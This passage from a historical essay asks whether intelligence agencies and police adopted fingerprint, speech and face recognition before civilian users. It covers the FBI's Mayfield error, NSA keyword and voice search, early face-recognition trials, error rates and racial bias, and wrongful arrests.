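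Such a coincidence is much more likely in a large search. Suppose that one finger in 100 million is similar enough to a given crime-scene print to confuse an expert. If detectives already have an innocent suspect, the chance that one of his ten fingers is that similar is one in ten million. IAFIS held prints from more than 47 million people, or about 470 million fingers, so it would contain four or five such lookalikes on average. The software is designed to list the most similar prints, so it will list these lookalikes even when the right person is not in the database. A fingerprint examiner from the US Postal Inspection Service, who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated other examiners' mistakes, told the inspector general's office that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which had started with a computer search.

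The software had worked as intended, and the FBI's examiners could still have rejected Mayfield. But once they had found the ten similar points, they began to see others in blurred parts of the print because Mayfield's finger had them. Five of these points had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The upper left of the print did not match Mayfield at all. The examiners explained this as a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, although the ridges ran continuously across the gap. A second examiner confirmed the match knowing that a colleague had already made it, and the head of the unit agreed.

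On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". It sent an examiner to Madrid on 21 April to argue its case. When journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence, and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers also agreed with the FBI. That same day, the Spanish police announced that the print was Daoud's. Mayfield left detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

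The inspector general's office blamed the error on the similarity of the prints, the examiners' circular reasoning and the laboratory's overconfidence. The examiners learned that Mayfield was a Muslim after they first identified him but before the Spanish objected. The office concluded that his religion and his work for a convicted terrorist probably made the laboratory slower to reconsider, and one examiner admitted as much. Some outside experts on a panel convened by the FBI also blamed excessive faith in the software. The inspector general's office was not persuaded, because the first examiner had run searches on at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match.

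The Spanish police could expose the mistake because they had the same print, their own examiners and another suspect. If the bag had turned up in Oregon, there might have been no other agency able to challenge the FBI. The FBI apologised to Mayfield, but at first it partly blamed the poor quality of the digital image Spain had sent. The inspector general's office examined and rejected that explanation.

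## Speech recognition: telephone companies, dictation and the NSA

Speech recognition is a fairer test of whether security agencies adopt first than fingerprint matching, which few institutions besides the police had much use for in the 1970s. Telephone companies, offices and spies all deal with large amounts of speech. Speech recognition includes three tasks, and a program can be good at one but useless at another. Transcription turns everything a person says into text, keyword spotting finds chosen words, and speaker recognition identifies whose voice it is.

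### The Pentagon's speech programme

In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC review of machine translation, also attacked speech recognition in an article. He complained of "mad inventors and unreliable engineers" and argued that understanding speech was too difficult for any machine. In the survey *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, Wilpon (1994), who worked at the telephone company AT&T, recalls that Pierce's article reduced research but did not stop it.

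In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. A group of scientists set the target, which was a system that could accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It had to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary within a restricted subject and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time.

In September 1976, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy, a system that beat the target. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that it handled 1,011 words and got the meaning wrong 5% of the time. Harpy stored all the sentences it could accept as a network, with each path representing one way of pronouncing one sentence. As the sound came in, the program compared it with the next step on each path. The number of paths multiplies with every word. If any of ten words can fill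 each position, there are a million possible six-word sentences. Harpy therefore kept only the best path so far and a "beam" of close rivals, so that it could recover if the best path later turned out to be wrong.

The conditions were favourable because Harpy's users were searching for documents in sentences that followed a fixed grammar, and the program had been tuned to their voices. In a separate test with spoken digits, it got 2% of words wrong. That rose to 7% when one set of sound patterns was used for 20 speakers, and to as much as 11% over a telephone. An eavesdropper has to handle unfamiliar voices, telephone lines and an unlimited vocabulary all at once.

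### Telephone companies and office dictation

One of the earliest operational systems belonged to a civilian employer, the State of Illinois. According to Moshier, the state installed a machine in April 1978 that let 4,000 of its employees dial long-distance calls by voice.

Telephone companies found much bigger uses for speech recognition by keeping the vocabulary small. In 1981 the Japanese company NTT opened a service that let bank customers ask for their balance using 16 words (the ten digits and six commands). More than 80% of Japanese telephones still had a rotary dial, so most callers could not press keys to answer a computer. By the early 1990s the service handled over 360 million calls a year, and about a quarter of its customers chose to speak to it. In the United States, the regional company Ameritech began using a two-word recogniser in 1989 to detect whether someone would accept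 a collect call, which the recipient pays for.

AT&T wanted to automate the caller's side of these calls as well. In its early trials, about 20% of responses included extra words or noise, such as "I want to make a collect call please". Existing recognisers failed on these replies because they matched every sound to a word in their vocabulary. AT&T developed keyword spotting, which could pick out "collect" and ignore the rest. It first deployed the technique in Spain in 1991, to recognise the words for one, two and three.

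The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* reported that the American service would start in Jacksonville and Seattle in June 1992. The system had to recognize only five spoken choices, and it transferred callers to a human operator when it couldn't recognize their speech. AT&T expected to need 3,000 to 6,000 fewer of its 18,000 operators. Wilpon estimated that by the end of 1993 the system would be automating more than a billion calls a year. Pierce had been right that machines could not match a stenographer, but he had overlooked how useful a system that recognized five words could be to a company, much as ALPAC had overlooked the usefulness of rough translation.

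The armed forces were well behind. *Military and Government Applications of Human-Machine Communication by Voice*, a chapter in the same 1994 volume as Wilpon's, drew on visits to the Army, Navy, Air Force, FBI and other bodies. It found that they were "generally not using" speech recognition in operational systems. The Air Force had tried voice control in F-16 fighters and the Army in helicopters, but many potential users thought the technology was not ready. The exceptions were a system for training air traffic controllers and the Postal Service's use of voice to enter zip codes. The chapter does not discuss the interception of calls.

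Transcribing unrestricted speech took longer. Dictation programs reached an effectively unlimited vocabulary in the late 1990s, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). James Baker led the 15-year development of the best known program, Dragon NaturallySpeaking. He had built an earlier system, Dragon, at Carnegie Mellon during the Pentagon's programme. His company aimed for the best recognition that an ordinary desktop computer could run in real time. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011.

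### Transcripts of little value

The NSA had speech recognition at about the same time as office workers. The evidence comes mostly from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, took from the agency. The most candid of these, the British SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group's *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), advised the domestic intelligence agency MI5. It says the NSA had been running Byblos, a transcription program from the American company BBN, for at least ten years, which means since 1999 or earlier, and at first had Dragon's software too. But routine use may have come later, because GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, licensed Byblos in 2002 partly on the grounds that the NSA was already using it "as a research system".

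To measure accuracy, researchers compare a program's output with a careful human transcript and calculate the word error rate:

E = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the human transcript, S is the number the program replaced with others, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. The rate can exceed 100% because the program can add any number of words.

GCHQ and MI5 tested three programs on intercepted calls, mostly between people with Northern Irish accents. The table shows the results after GCHQ and IBM had retuned the first two programs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

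| Program | Words right | Word error rate | Words added per 100 spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN's Byblos | 45% | 60% | 5 |
| IBM's Attila | 42% | 76% | 18 |
| SAIL Labs' system | 20% | 101% | 21 |

The version of Byblos that BBN had delivered was worse. It transcribed the end of one remark, "maybe some time thursday morning", as "but the coma mission and mourn". GCHQ had been using Byblos operationally since about 2004, but the working group judged that its unaided transcripts were too inaccurate to have any value. The group estimated that the best error rate any system could achieve was 30–40%, given hundreds of hours of suitable training data.

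By comparison, Cambridge University Engineering Department had reached a 16% error rate on broadcast news in an open evaluation in 1997. Newsreaders are much easier to transcribe than people chatting on the phone, so this does not show that Cambridge was ahead of the NSA. The working group's results for Byblos allow a fairer comparison. They cover two kinds of American English: recordings made for public research, often of students paid to talk to each other, and recordings that the NSA used to check the security of American communications. When Byblos was trained on the public recordings, its error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on the NSA's material than on the public material. Training on the NSA's own recordings reduced that gap by about 13 points.

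So the agency's advantage was its recordings, which helped it with its own kind of audio. The program came from a company, and IBM had just narrowly beaten a joint entry from BBN and Cambridge in the Pentagon's latest evaluation. Using the recordings was expensive, because someone first had to transcribe them by hand, at about £1,500 per hour of speech. The working group also found that accuracy improved only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal gain required doubling the data. Going from 300 to 600 hours would cost £450,000, and repeating the improvement would cost another £900,000. Technology companies later collected vast amounts of speech from people using their phones. Huang and colleagues attribute the industry's competitive edge mostly to such data, which makes a lasting NSA lead in general transcription unlikely.

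### Searching millions of calls

An analyst can use a transcript that is too poor to read. Suppose a program catches a given word 45% of the time, and each miss is independent of the others. If the speakers use the word n times in a call, the chance that a search finds the call is

1 − 0.55ⁿ

The chance of detecting a keyword at least once in a call is 45% if the speaker uses it once, 83% if they use it three times and 95% if they use it five times. Misses are not fully independent, because a bad line or a strong accent affects the whole call, so the true figures for three and five uses would be somewhat lower.

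An agency can also tell the program what to expect. A recogniser looks for the sequence of words W that best explains the sound X, which usually means the one with the highest value of

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely people are to say them. GCHQ raised the second term for the words it was looking for. GCHQ first used this to search for telephone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug traffickers, and detected them reliably with a recogniser whose ordinary error rate was above 100%.

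The NSA did this on a much larger scale. The Intercept's *The Computers Are Listening* (May 2015) describes RHINEHART, a tool the agency introduced in 2004. Analysts could use it to check incoming calls against lists of words or to search months of stored calls. Terrorism analysts looked for terms such as "detonator" and "hydrogen peroxide". By 2006 RHINEHART was in use throughout the agency. The Snowden Archive's catalogue entry for the NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006) calls the 2004 version a prototype, so operational use may have begun at any point between 2004 and 2006.

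Its successor, VoiceRT, started in Baghdad in 2006. The NSA intended it to index a million pieces of recorded speech a day. The agency replaced VoiceRT in 2011 and 2012 with a faster system, apparently called SPIRITFIRE, which it planned to have in operation by 2013. SPIRITFIRE was meant to transcribe both sides of a conversation as well as search for keywords. Thomas Drake, a former NSA official who had trained in voice processing, told The Intercept that the agency put up with imperfect transcripts because, after the attacks of September 2001, it was collecting far more calls than its staff could listen to.

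The intelligence agencies' research funding followed the same priority. *Babel Overview* (2011), from IARPA, which funds research for them, describes a programme to build speech recognition quickly for new languages. The programme would judge progress by how well systems found spoken terms, and use word error rate only where appropriate.

Most accounts of success come from the NSA's internal newsletter, written by staff promoting the tools to their colleagues. These accounts describe calls that a search found and rarely mention the ones it missed. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group was less enthusiastic. It noted that GCHQ had struggled to persuade analysts to suggest words to look for, and it expected searching for words to bring less short-term benefit than recognising speakers.

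### Recognising a voice

Speaker-recognition software builds a statistical model of a voice, often called a voiceprint, from features that depend on things like pitch and the shape of the mouth. A bank uses this for verification, comparing a caller's voice with that of the one customer he claims to be. An intelligence agency more often wants identification, which means comparing one target's voice with every call it has collected. As with fingerprints, searching a large collection is more likely to produce a false match than checking one person.

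In January 2018 The Intercept reported that the NSA had been using speaker recognition on intercepted calls since at least 2003. The documents it drew on, dated from 2004 to 2012, show the technology improving. Around the time of the Iraq war, analysts used it to confirm that a recording was of Saddam Hussein. In 2006 an analyst complained that the new voice tools were very slow and kept crashing. A year later, when Iran's president visited the United Nations in New York, the NSA targeted the phones of as many of his 143 delegates as it could and identified the foreign minister's conversations by voice. By 2010 the NSA's VoiceRT system could process more than 25 foreign languages. Some targets had begun to disguise their voices electronically, and a new program found at least 80 disguised voices in Yemen among more than a million recordings.

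The NSA boasted in a 2008 document that voiceprints, unlike fingerprints and photographs of faces, are "where NSA reigns supreme". The claim is plausible because the agency had an unrivalled collection of voices, but according to GCHQ's minutes from 2009, GCHQ was reporting on one of Iraq's vice-presidents faster than the NSA, which then gave up the task.

Commercial speaker verification developed in parallel, partly with government help. The US Air Force began paying Texas Instruments to work on it in 1972. In the early 1990s AT&T, Sprint and MCI were testing telephone services that would check a customer's voice, and Wilpon expected them to go on sale in 1994. Speech Technology's *Knock Knock Who's There* describes SpeakerKey, an NSA-linked verification program that the manufacturer ITT later sold to phone companies and banks. Smart speakers that could tell family members apart were still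 new when The Intercept published its report.

### Who was first

| Task | Early open users | NSA's first documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a few set words | State of Illinois, 1978; NTT, 1981 | Unknown |
| Transcribing free speech | Office dictation, late 1990s | By 1999, perhaps only for research |
| Spotting keywords in short replies | AT&T, 1991 | Unknown |
| Searching recorded conversations in bulk | Unknown | 2004–06 |
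| Verifying a speaker | Phone companies, about 1994 | Unknown |
| Finding a known voice among many calls | Unknown | By 2003 |

Civil users adopted systems that recognise a few set words many years before the armed forces did. AT&T was also spotting keywords more than a decade before RHINEHART, and at a higher daily volume than the NSA planned for VoiceRT, although its callers were answering a question with one of five expected replies. Civil and government users adopted automatic transcription at about the same time.

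The NSA probably led in searching ordinary conversations for any word an analyst chose. This is uncertain because call centres also record huge numbers of conversations and have their own reasons to search them. The NSA's lead in finding a known voice among millions of calls seems more certain. But hardly anyone else had both the calls and a reason to search them for one person's voice, so this lead is weak evidence of how quickly security agencies adopt technology that everyone wants.

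### Eleven years of silence, and fifteen

Reports based on leaked documents made RHINEHART public in 2015, eleven years after its introduction, and the NSA's speaker recognition public in 2018, about fifteen years after its first documented use. The delay for speech-to-text was at least 16 years if counted from the NSA's use of Byblos.

The technology was not secret. DARPA had openly funded speech research since the 1970s, and in 1999 Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, drew attention to an NSA patent that mentioned "machine transcribed speech". An NSA guide from 2011 lists the existence of the agency's speech-to-text models as unclassified. But outsiders could not find out when the agency used them or on whose calls. In a second article, The Intercept (2015) reports that Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' chief lawyer, would not acknowledge that the techniques existed. The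 secret budget that Congress receives each year mentioned speech recognition, but the public reports of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, did not. The board's chairman told The Intercept that those reports contained only what the agencies had agreed to declassify.

Telephone companies were much more open about their mistakes. In early 1990 the regional company NYNEX began using speech recognition on calls to disconnected numbers, at first about 20,000 a day. *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions* (Yashchin and Ortel, 1991) reports the error figures. When callers simply read out the number they had dialled, the system got 85% of the digits right but only 49% of the complete numbers. NYNEX had little reason to hide these errors, since callers would notice anyway when the system got their number wrong.

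Independent researchers could also run or assess the systems themselves. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared machines with people on six public collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The researchers did not need the companies' permission, because anyone could pay to have a recording transcribed.

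Four years later, Koenecke and other colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper program and found that it invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of their recordings. Hospitals were already using tools built on Whisper to write up conversations between doctors and patients. Invented text is harder to spot than the garbled output of Byblos because it reads like something a person might have said. To catch it, a doctor has to remember the conversation or check the recording.

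Nobody has published a comparable study of the NSA's systems. Steve Young, a speech researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that some academics had once been keen to see how the agency was doing, but could not get near the real data without working there and passing its vetting. The British assessment included a warning that the available models were strongly biased towards American English, and the academics might have found a similar bias at the NSA. Most people whose calls the NSA intercepts are foreigners. They have no way of knowing if a search misses one of their calls or matches the wrong voice, and the leaked documents give no overall rate for either kind of error.

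## Face recognition: casinos, licence offices and police

Few institutions other than intelligence agencies need to find one voice among millions of calls, but many want to check faces. Even so, intelligence agencies paid for some of the earliest face recognition research. In the early 1960s the mathematician Woody Bledsoe was president of Panoramic Research, a Californian company whose main clients were the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, according to UT Austin News' *That Time a UT Professor and AI Pioneer Wound Up* (2024). He addressed *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) to the King-Hurley Research Group, which a 1978 *Washington Post* article and a 1979 book identify as a CIA front. In 2014 the CIA refused a request for records of the project and would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

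Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, a survey of the photographs that researchers use to test face recognition, describe Bledsoe's approach. He turned each face into a list of distances between its features, such as the width of the mouth. A computer can then compare two faces, a and b, by combining the differences between their lists:

D = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Suppose a suspect's eyes are 60 units apart and his mouth is 50 units wide. A man in the police album with measurements of 61 and 52 is at a distance of 2.2 from the suspect, and one with 66 and 47 is at 6.7, so the first is the better candidate. The measurements change when someone turns his head, so Bledsoe had to correct for this. He could process only about 40 pictures an hour. In 1964 he concluded that recognising people from a large group by machine was "beyond the state of the art". There is no public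 evidence that the CIA used his method.

By the early 1990s researchers had a faster method called eigenfaces. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers. The program treats it as an average face plus a few dozen standard patterns, p, each added in a different amount, w:

face ≈ average face + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The patterns are the same for everybody, so the computer only has to compare the amounts. But a shadow across the face changes the pixels, and therefore the amounts, even though the person is the same.

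Researchers were then reporting success rates above 95%, but usually on fewer than 50 people and with their own photographs, so nobody could compare their programs. In September 1993 the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office began a programme called FERET to fix this. It wanted tools for security, intelligence and police staff. According to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, a history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the office funded five research teams and built a shared collection of 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Some people sat for photographs more than two years apart, which let researchers measure the effect of ageing for the first time. In the last test, in September 1996, each program compared 3,323 images with 3,816 others, or about 12.7 million pairs. FERET cost just over $6.5 million, and many of the programs it tested became the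 basis of commercial products.

### Casinos, cheques and driving licences

The first customers for those products included businesses with a fraud problem. In June 1997 the company Mr. Payroll started up a cheque-cashing machine in a convenience store in Fort Worth, Texas, according to ATM Marketplace (2002). Sausner explains in *Security* that customers identified themselves with a social security number and their face. If the software did not recognise someone, an employee compared the person with the stored photograph over a video link. The company and its successor later installed 500 machines.

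The Trump Marina casino in Atlantic City also installed a system in 1997, and caught eight baccarat cheats three days later. CBS News' *Smile! You're On Casino Camera* traces the software to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had held one of the FERET contracts. The casino was therefore probably benefiting from research the Defense Department had sponsored for spies and police. It had photographs of about 10,000 known or suspected cheats. In a demonstration in 2001, an operator zoomed in on a blackjack player, entered "white", "male" and "21", and got 386 possible matches. Staff looked through them nine at a time and found no match for the player.

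Police began using face recognition soon afterwards. The Los Angeles County sheriff's department activated its system on 7 November 1997 and arrested a carjacking suspect with its help three days later, according to Washington Technology (1997). The software searched police mugshots and driving-licence photographs for faces resembling a sketch or a still from a security camera.

West Virginia's licence offices began at about the same time. Wheeler's June 1998 report says their system had been in place since the previous October, whereas Security Sales & Integration's *West Virginia DMV Adopts Polaroid's and Visionics' Facial ID Software* (2000) gives March 1998. At first the software only compared applicants with the photographs on their existing licences. A later version could compare a photograph with the rest of the state's file, so an office could catch someone who applied under two names.

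| User | Operational use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque-cashing machines | June 1997 | 0 years |
| Atlantic City casino | 1997 | 0 years |
| Los Angeles County sheriff | November 1997 | under 1 year |
| West Virginia licence offices | October 1997 to March 1998 | under 1 year |
| US visa checks | 2004 | 7 years |
| iPhone owners | 2017 | 20 years |

The first four started within about a year of one another, and the record is patchy, so this is a tie. The one piece of evidence for an earlier police lead is a history of biometrics by the US National Science and Technology Council, which states that a Los Angeles County sheriff's station was searching digitised mugshots with a semi-automatic system in 1988. Little is known about how well it worked or how often officers used it.

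An intelligence agency could also have used face recognition secretly before 1997. In *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, King (2024) mentions leading a CIA team that delivered systems for "identity intelligence", a field that includes face recognition. But the Defense Department designed FERET partly to find out whether automatic face recognition was viable. It would have been odd to fund that if another agency already had a reliable system.

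### The Super Bowl and the trials that followed

The businesses and licence offices had chosen fairly easy tasks. Their subjects stood in front of a camera, or an operator picked out one suspicious person and checked the results by eye. Police set themselves the harder task of finding wanted people in a crowd.

In October 1998 London's Metropolitan Police and the east London borough council of Newham began a six-month trial of a face-recognition system called Mandrake. It set off an alarm when a street camera picked up a face on the police list, and a security officer then decided whether to call a patrol (Burrell 1998, *Face-recognition CCTV launched*). The police claimed an 80% "hit" rate, though the system had struggled with poor cameras at a football ground (Bennetto 1998, *New spy system to 'map' suspects*). Newham kept using face recognition after the trial. In 2002 the *Guardian* journalist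 James Meek had his face added to the borough's list and walked in front of its cameras, but the software, by then a product called FaceIt, never spotted him (Meek 2002). The council explained that he had passed a camera side on.

On 28 January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, secretly scanned the faces of about 100,000 people arriving for the Super Bowl. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals* (2001) reported that, according to police, the cameras had identified 19 people with criminal histories, none of them significant. Route Fifty's *We can see clearly now*, written about six years later, states that every match was false. The police made no arrests, so there is no independent check on either account. Woodward's *Super Bowl Surveillance* (2001) defended the scan as a sensible precaution and pointed out that crime in Newham had fallen. But Newham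 had also installed 300 cameras, and Woodward conceded that criminals might have gone elsewhere.

Tampa's police next tried the software in the nightlife district of Ybor City. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against such surveillance, used Florida's open-records law to get the operators' logs. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) reports 14 alerts over four days in July 2001, all of them false. In two cases the software had matched a man with a woman. The police stopped using it that August and blamed a reorganisation. A spokesman admitted that "it didn't work" when they scrapped it in 2003.

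By then Virginia Beach was the only American city still scanning crowds, according to the Los Angeles Times article *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*, and after a year it had made no arrests either. At Boston's Logan Airport, two systems recognised volunteers posing as terrorists 153 times and missed them 96 times, a success rate of 61%. The airport decided not to adopt either system.

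A little arithmetic explains much of the trouble. If the chance of a false match between two faces is f, and the police have N people on their list, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

This assumes that the comparisons are independent. In the US government's 2002 test of commercial systems, the best programs failed to recognise the right person 20% of the time when the false-match rate, f, was one in 1,000. Virginia Beach had about 1,000 people on its list, so at that rate 63% of innocent passers-by would have triggered an alarm. Police could reduce f to one in a million, and only one innocent passer-by in 1,000 would then trigger an alarm, but the software would miss many more of the people they wanted. Even at that lower rate, scanning all of Ybor City's visitors on a typical Friday, about 125,000 people, would have produced 125 false alarms a night.

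### Phones, borders and police today

Face recognition improved greatly once researchers began using neural networks. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, much as Bledsoe did, but it learns what to measure from example photographs. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace reached 97.35% accuracy at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, close to human performance. Facebook had trained it on four million images from its users. The company had been suggesting names for people in users' photographs since about 2010, so it already had a use for the technology as well as the data to train it.

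Apple brought face recognition to many more people in November 2017 with the iPhone X. The phone projects a pattern of infrared dots to measure the shape of a face, and compares it only with its owner's. Some Android phones had offered a less secure version since 2011.

Border forces took longer to adopt face recognition. In June 1997 the US immigration service was considering a lane at Otay Mesa, on the Mexican border, that would recognise drivers by face and voice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Border Crossing Made Easy*. Stanley and Steinhardt report that the service abandoned an experiment with identifying people in cars. In January 2016 officials at Otay Mesa were testing face scans on pedestrians who were not US citizens (Wagner, 2016). Israel, however, was using face recognition to admit Palestinian workers by 2001. A US rule that took effect in December 2025 lets border officers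 photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the country. The European Union began recording the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors in October 2025.

British police have returned to scanning crowds on a large scale. They scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. They also run more than 25,000 searches a month on stored images, using a database of over 19 million custody photographs. In Newham, where the street trials began, the council's head of community safety, Virdee, now opposes the technology, calling it a potential threat to civil liberties in *Statement on the use of facial recognition technology in Newham*. But other councils are adopting it themselves. North Tyneside and Preston each have more than 100 cameras capable of facial recognition,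 according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*.

American police mostly use face recognition to search stored photographs, but some have used it to identify people on the spot without telling the public. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that police in New Orleans had been receiving live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras for about two years, despite a city ordinance restricting such use. A month later the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked emails, that immigration officers were identifying people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

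### Chinese police as customers

The best evidence of how police spending affects the face recognition industry comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 2,997,105 government procurement contracts of all kinds from 2013 to 2019. They matched these with a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies, mainly police. They also collected reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and counted the software products each firm registered with the government.

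Local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. The researchers called a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest. They compared each firm's output before and after its first such contract. Two years later, firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and firms became about three times as likely to start exporting.

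Protests may be more common in fast-growing cities, where software firms would have expanded anyway, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the effect of unrest from that of growth. Weather affects whether people go out to protest, but a rainy month has little direct effect on how many programs a firm releases over the next two years. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather alone would predict in each place, then reclassified the contracts using predicted instead of actual unrest. The results were similar. The method would fail if the weather affected firms in some other way, such as through the local economy, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

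They used the weather again to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more face recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no such effect.

The study is strong evidence that police demand shaped the Chinese industry, but it does not show that police were the first users. Its contracts start in 2013, sixteen years after the casinos and cheque-cashing machines, and cover only government buyers, so a private bank or shop that adopted the technology earlier would not appear. On average, firms had registered 22 products before winning a contract, nine of them for commercial use. A registered product may never have found a customer, so this does not prove that businesses came first either.

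### Accuracy and race

Face recognition is now very accurate when the photographs are good. In NIST's tests, the failure rate of the best programs fell twentyfold between 2014 and 2018, to 0.2%. In 2025 a program from the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% when searching photographs of 12 million people.

Recognising faces is harder with street cameras. Raji and Fried cite eight London trials between 2016 and 2018 in which 96% of the alerts were false, partly because hardly anyone in the crowd was on the watchlist. Results have since improved. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from about 3.1 million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, although eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force cannot count how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

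Government testers noticed early that accuracy varied between groups. The 2002 test was the most comprehensive up to that time, according to Government Technology's *Verification Technology Improves*. The leading programs in it recognised men more often than women and older people more often than the young. But the largest set of photographs came from Mexican visa applicants, so the test could show little about differences between races. In 2012 researchers, including an FBI scientist, found that several commercial programs were less accurate on Black people, women and young adults.

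The subject attracted wide attention only in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women but below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so the results did not prove that police searches had the same bias. In the same year the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a looser setting than the company recommended for police work.

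In December 2019, NIST published each developer's results from tests of 189 programs on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. Many programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two people from some groups than from others. False matches were generally most common among people from Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several programs from China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause. Some of the most accurate programs showed very little difference between groups when searching a database. NIST was far more open about these programs than police forces had been about their fingerprint software, but it did not test what officers did with the results.

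### The arrest of Robert Williams

Police use of face recognition came to light mostly through the people they arrested. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a poor still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which suggested an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a suburb. A detective then showed Williams's photograph, among others, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

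As in the Mayfield case, a large search had produced an innocent lookalike and a person then confirmed the match without independent evidence. Williams found out about the software only because a detective remarked during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong. The *New York Times* published his story in June 2020. His was the first publicly known case of its kind in the United States, although police there had been using face recognition for more than twenty years. Detroit's police chief said soon afterwards that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

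By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that software first suggested their names. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge, or whose case a prosecutor drops, may never find out.

A government test that finds a serious bias may not become public for some time. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. According to the *Guardian*, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter setting, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting too few leads. The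 share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The public learned of this in December 2025.

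## Computer vision: cheques, factories, missiles and drone video

Besides recognising faces, computers can use images to read handwriting, check products for faults, work out where a missile is and pick out a truck in a drone's video. These tasks need different methods and interest different institutions, so each has its own first user.

### Reading letters and cheques

In 1951 David Shepard, a codebreaker for the US armed forces, built a machine in his attic that could read printed text. *Reader's Digest* installed one of his machines in about 1955 to turn typed sales reports into punched cards. An oil company bought another to read credit card slips. The armed forces did not use the invention until later in the decade, when the Air Force acquired a machine to read typed messages.

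In Detroit in 1965, the US Post Office began sorting mail with a machine that read printed addresses. Three years later, Japan's post office was using machines from Toshiba to read handwritten digits. It had made the task easier by introducing a short postal code and asking people to write it in printed boxes.

In the 1950s banks developed a line of magnetic characters for the bottom of each cheque, according to Filestack's *From MNIST Classification to Intelligent Check Processing*. Machines could then sort cheques by account without reading handwriting, but a clerk still had to type in the amount, which the customer had usually written by hand.

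Researchers at the telephone company AT&T solved this with a neural network. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* reports that in 1989 the US Postal Service gave Yann LeCun's team 9,298 scans from handwritten ZIP codes. The team trained the network on 7,291 of them and tested it on the other 2,007, of which it read 95% correctly.

LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, describe how such a network works. It slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels x by the filter's numbers k, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

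output = b + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

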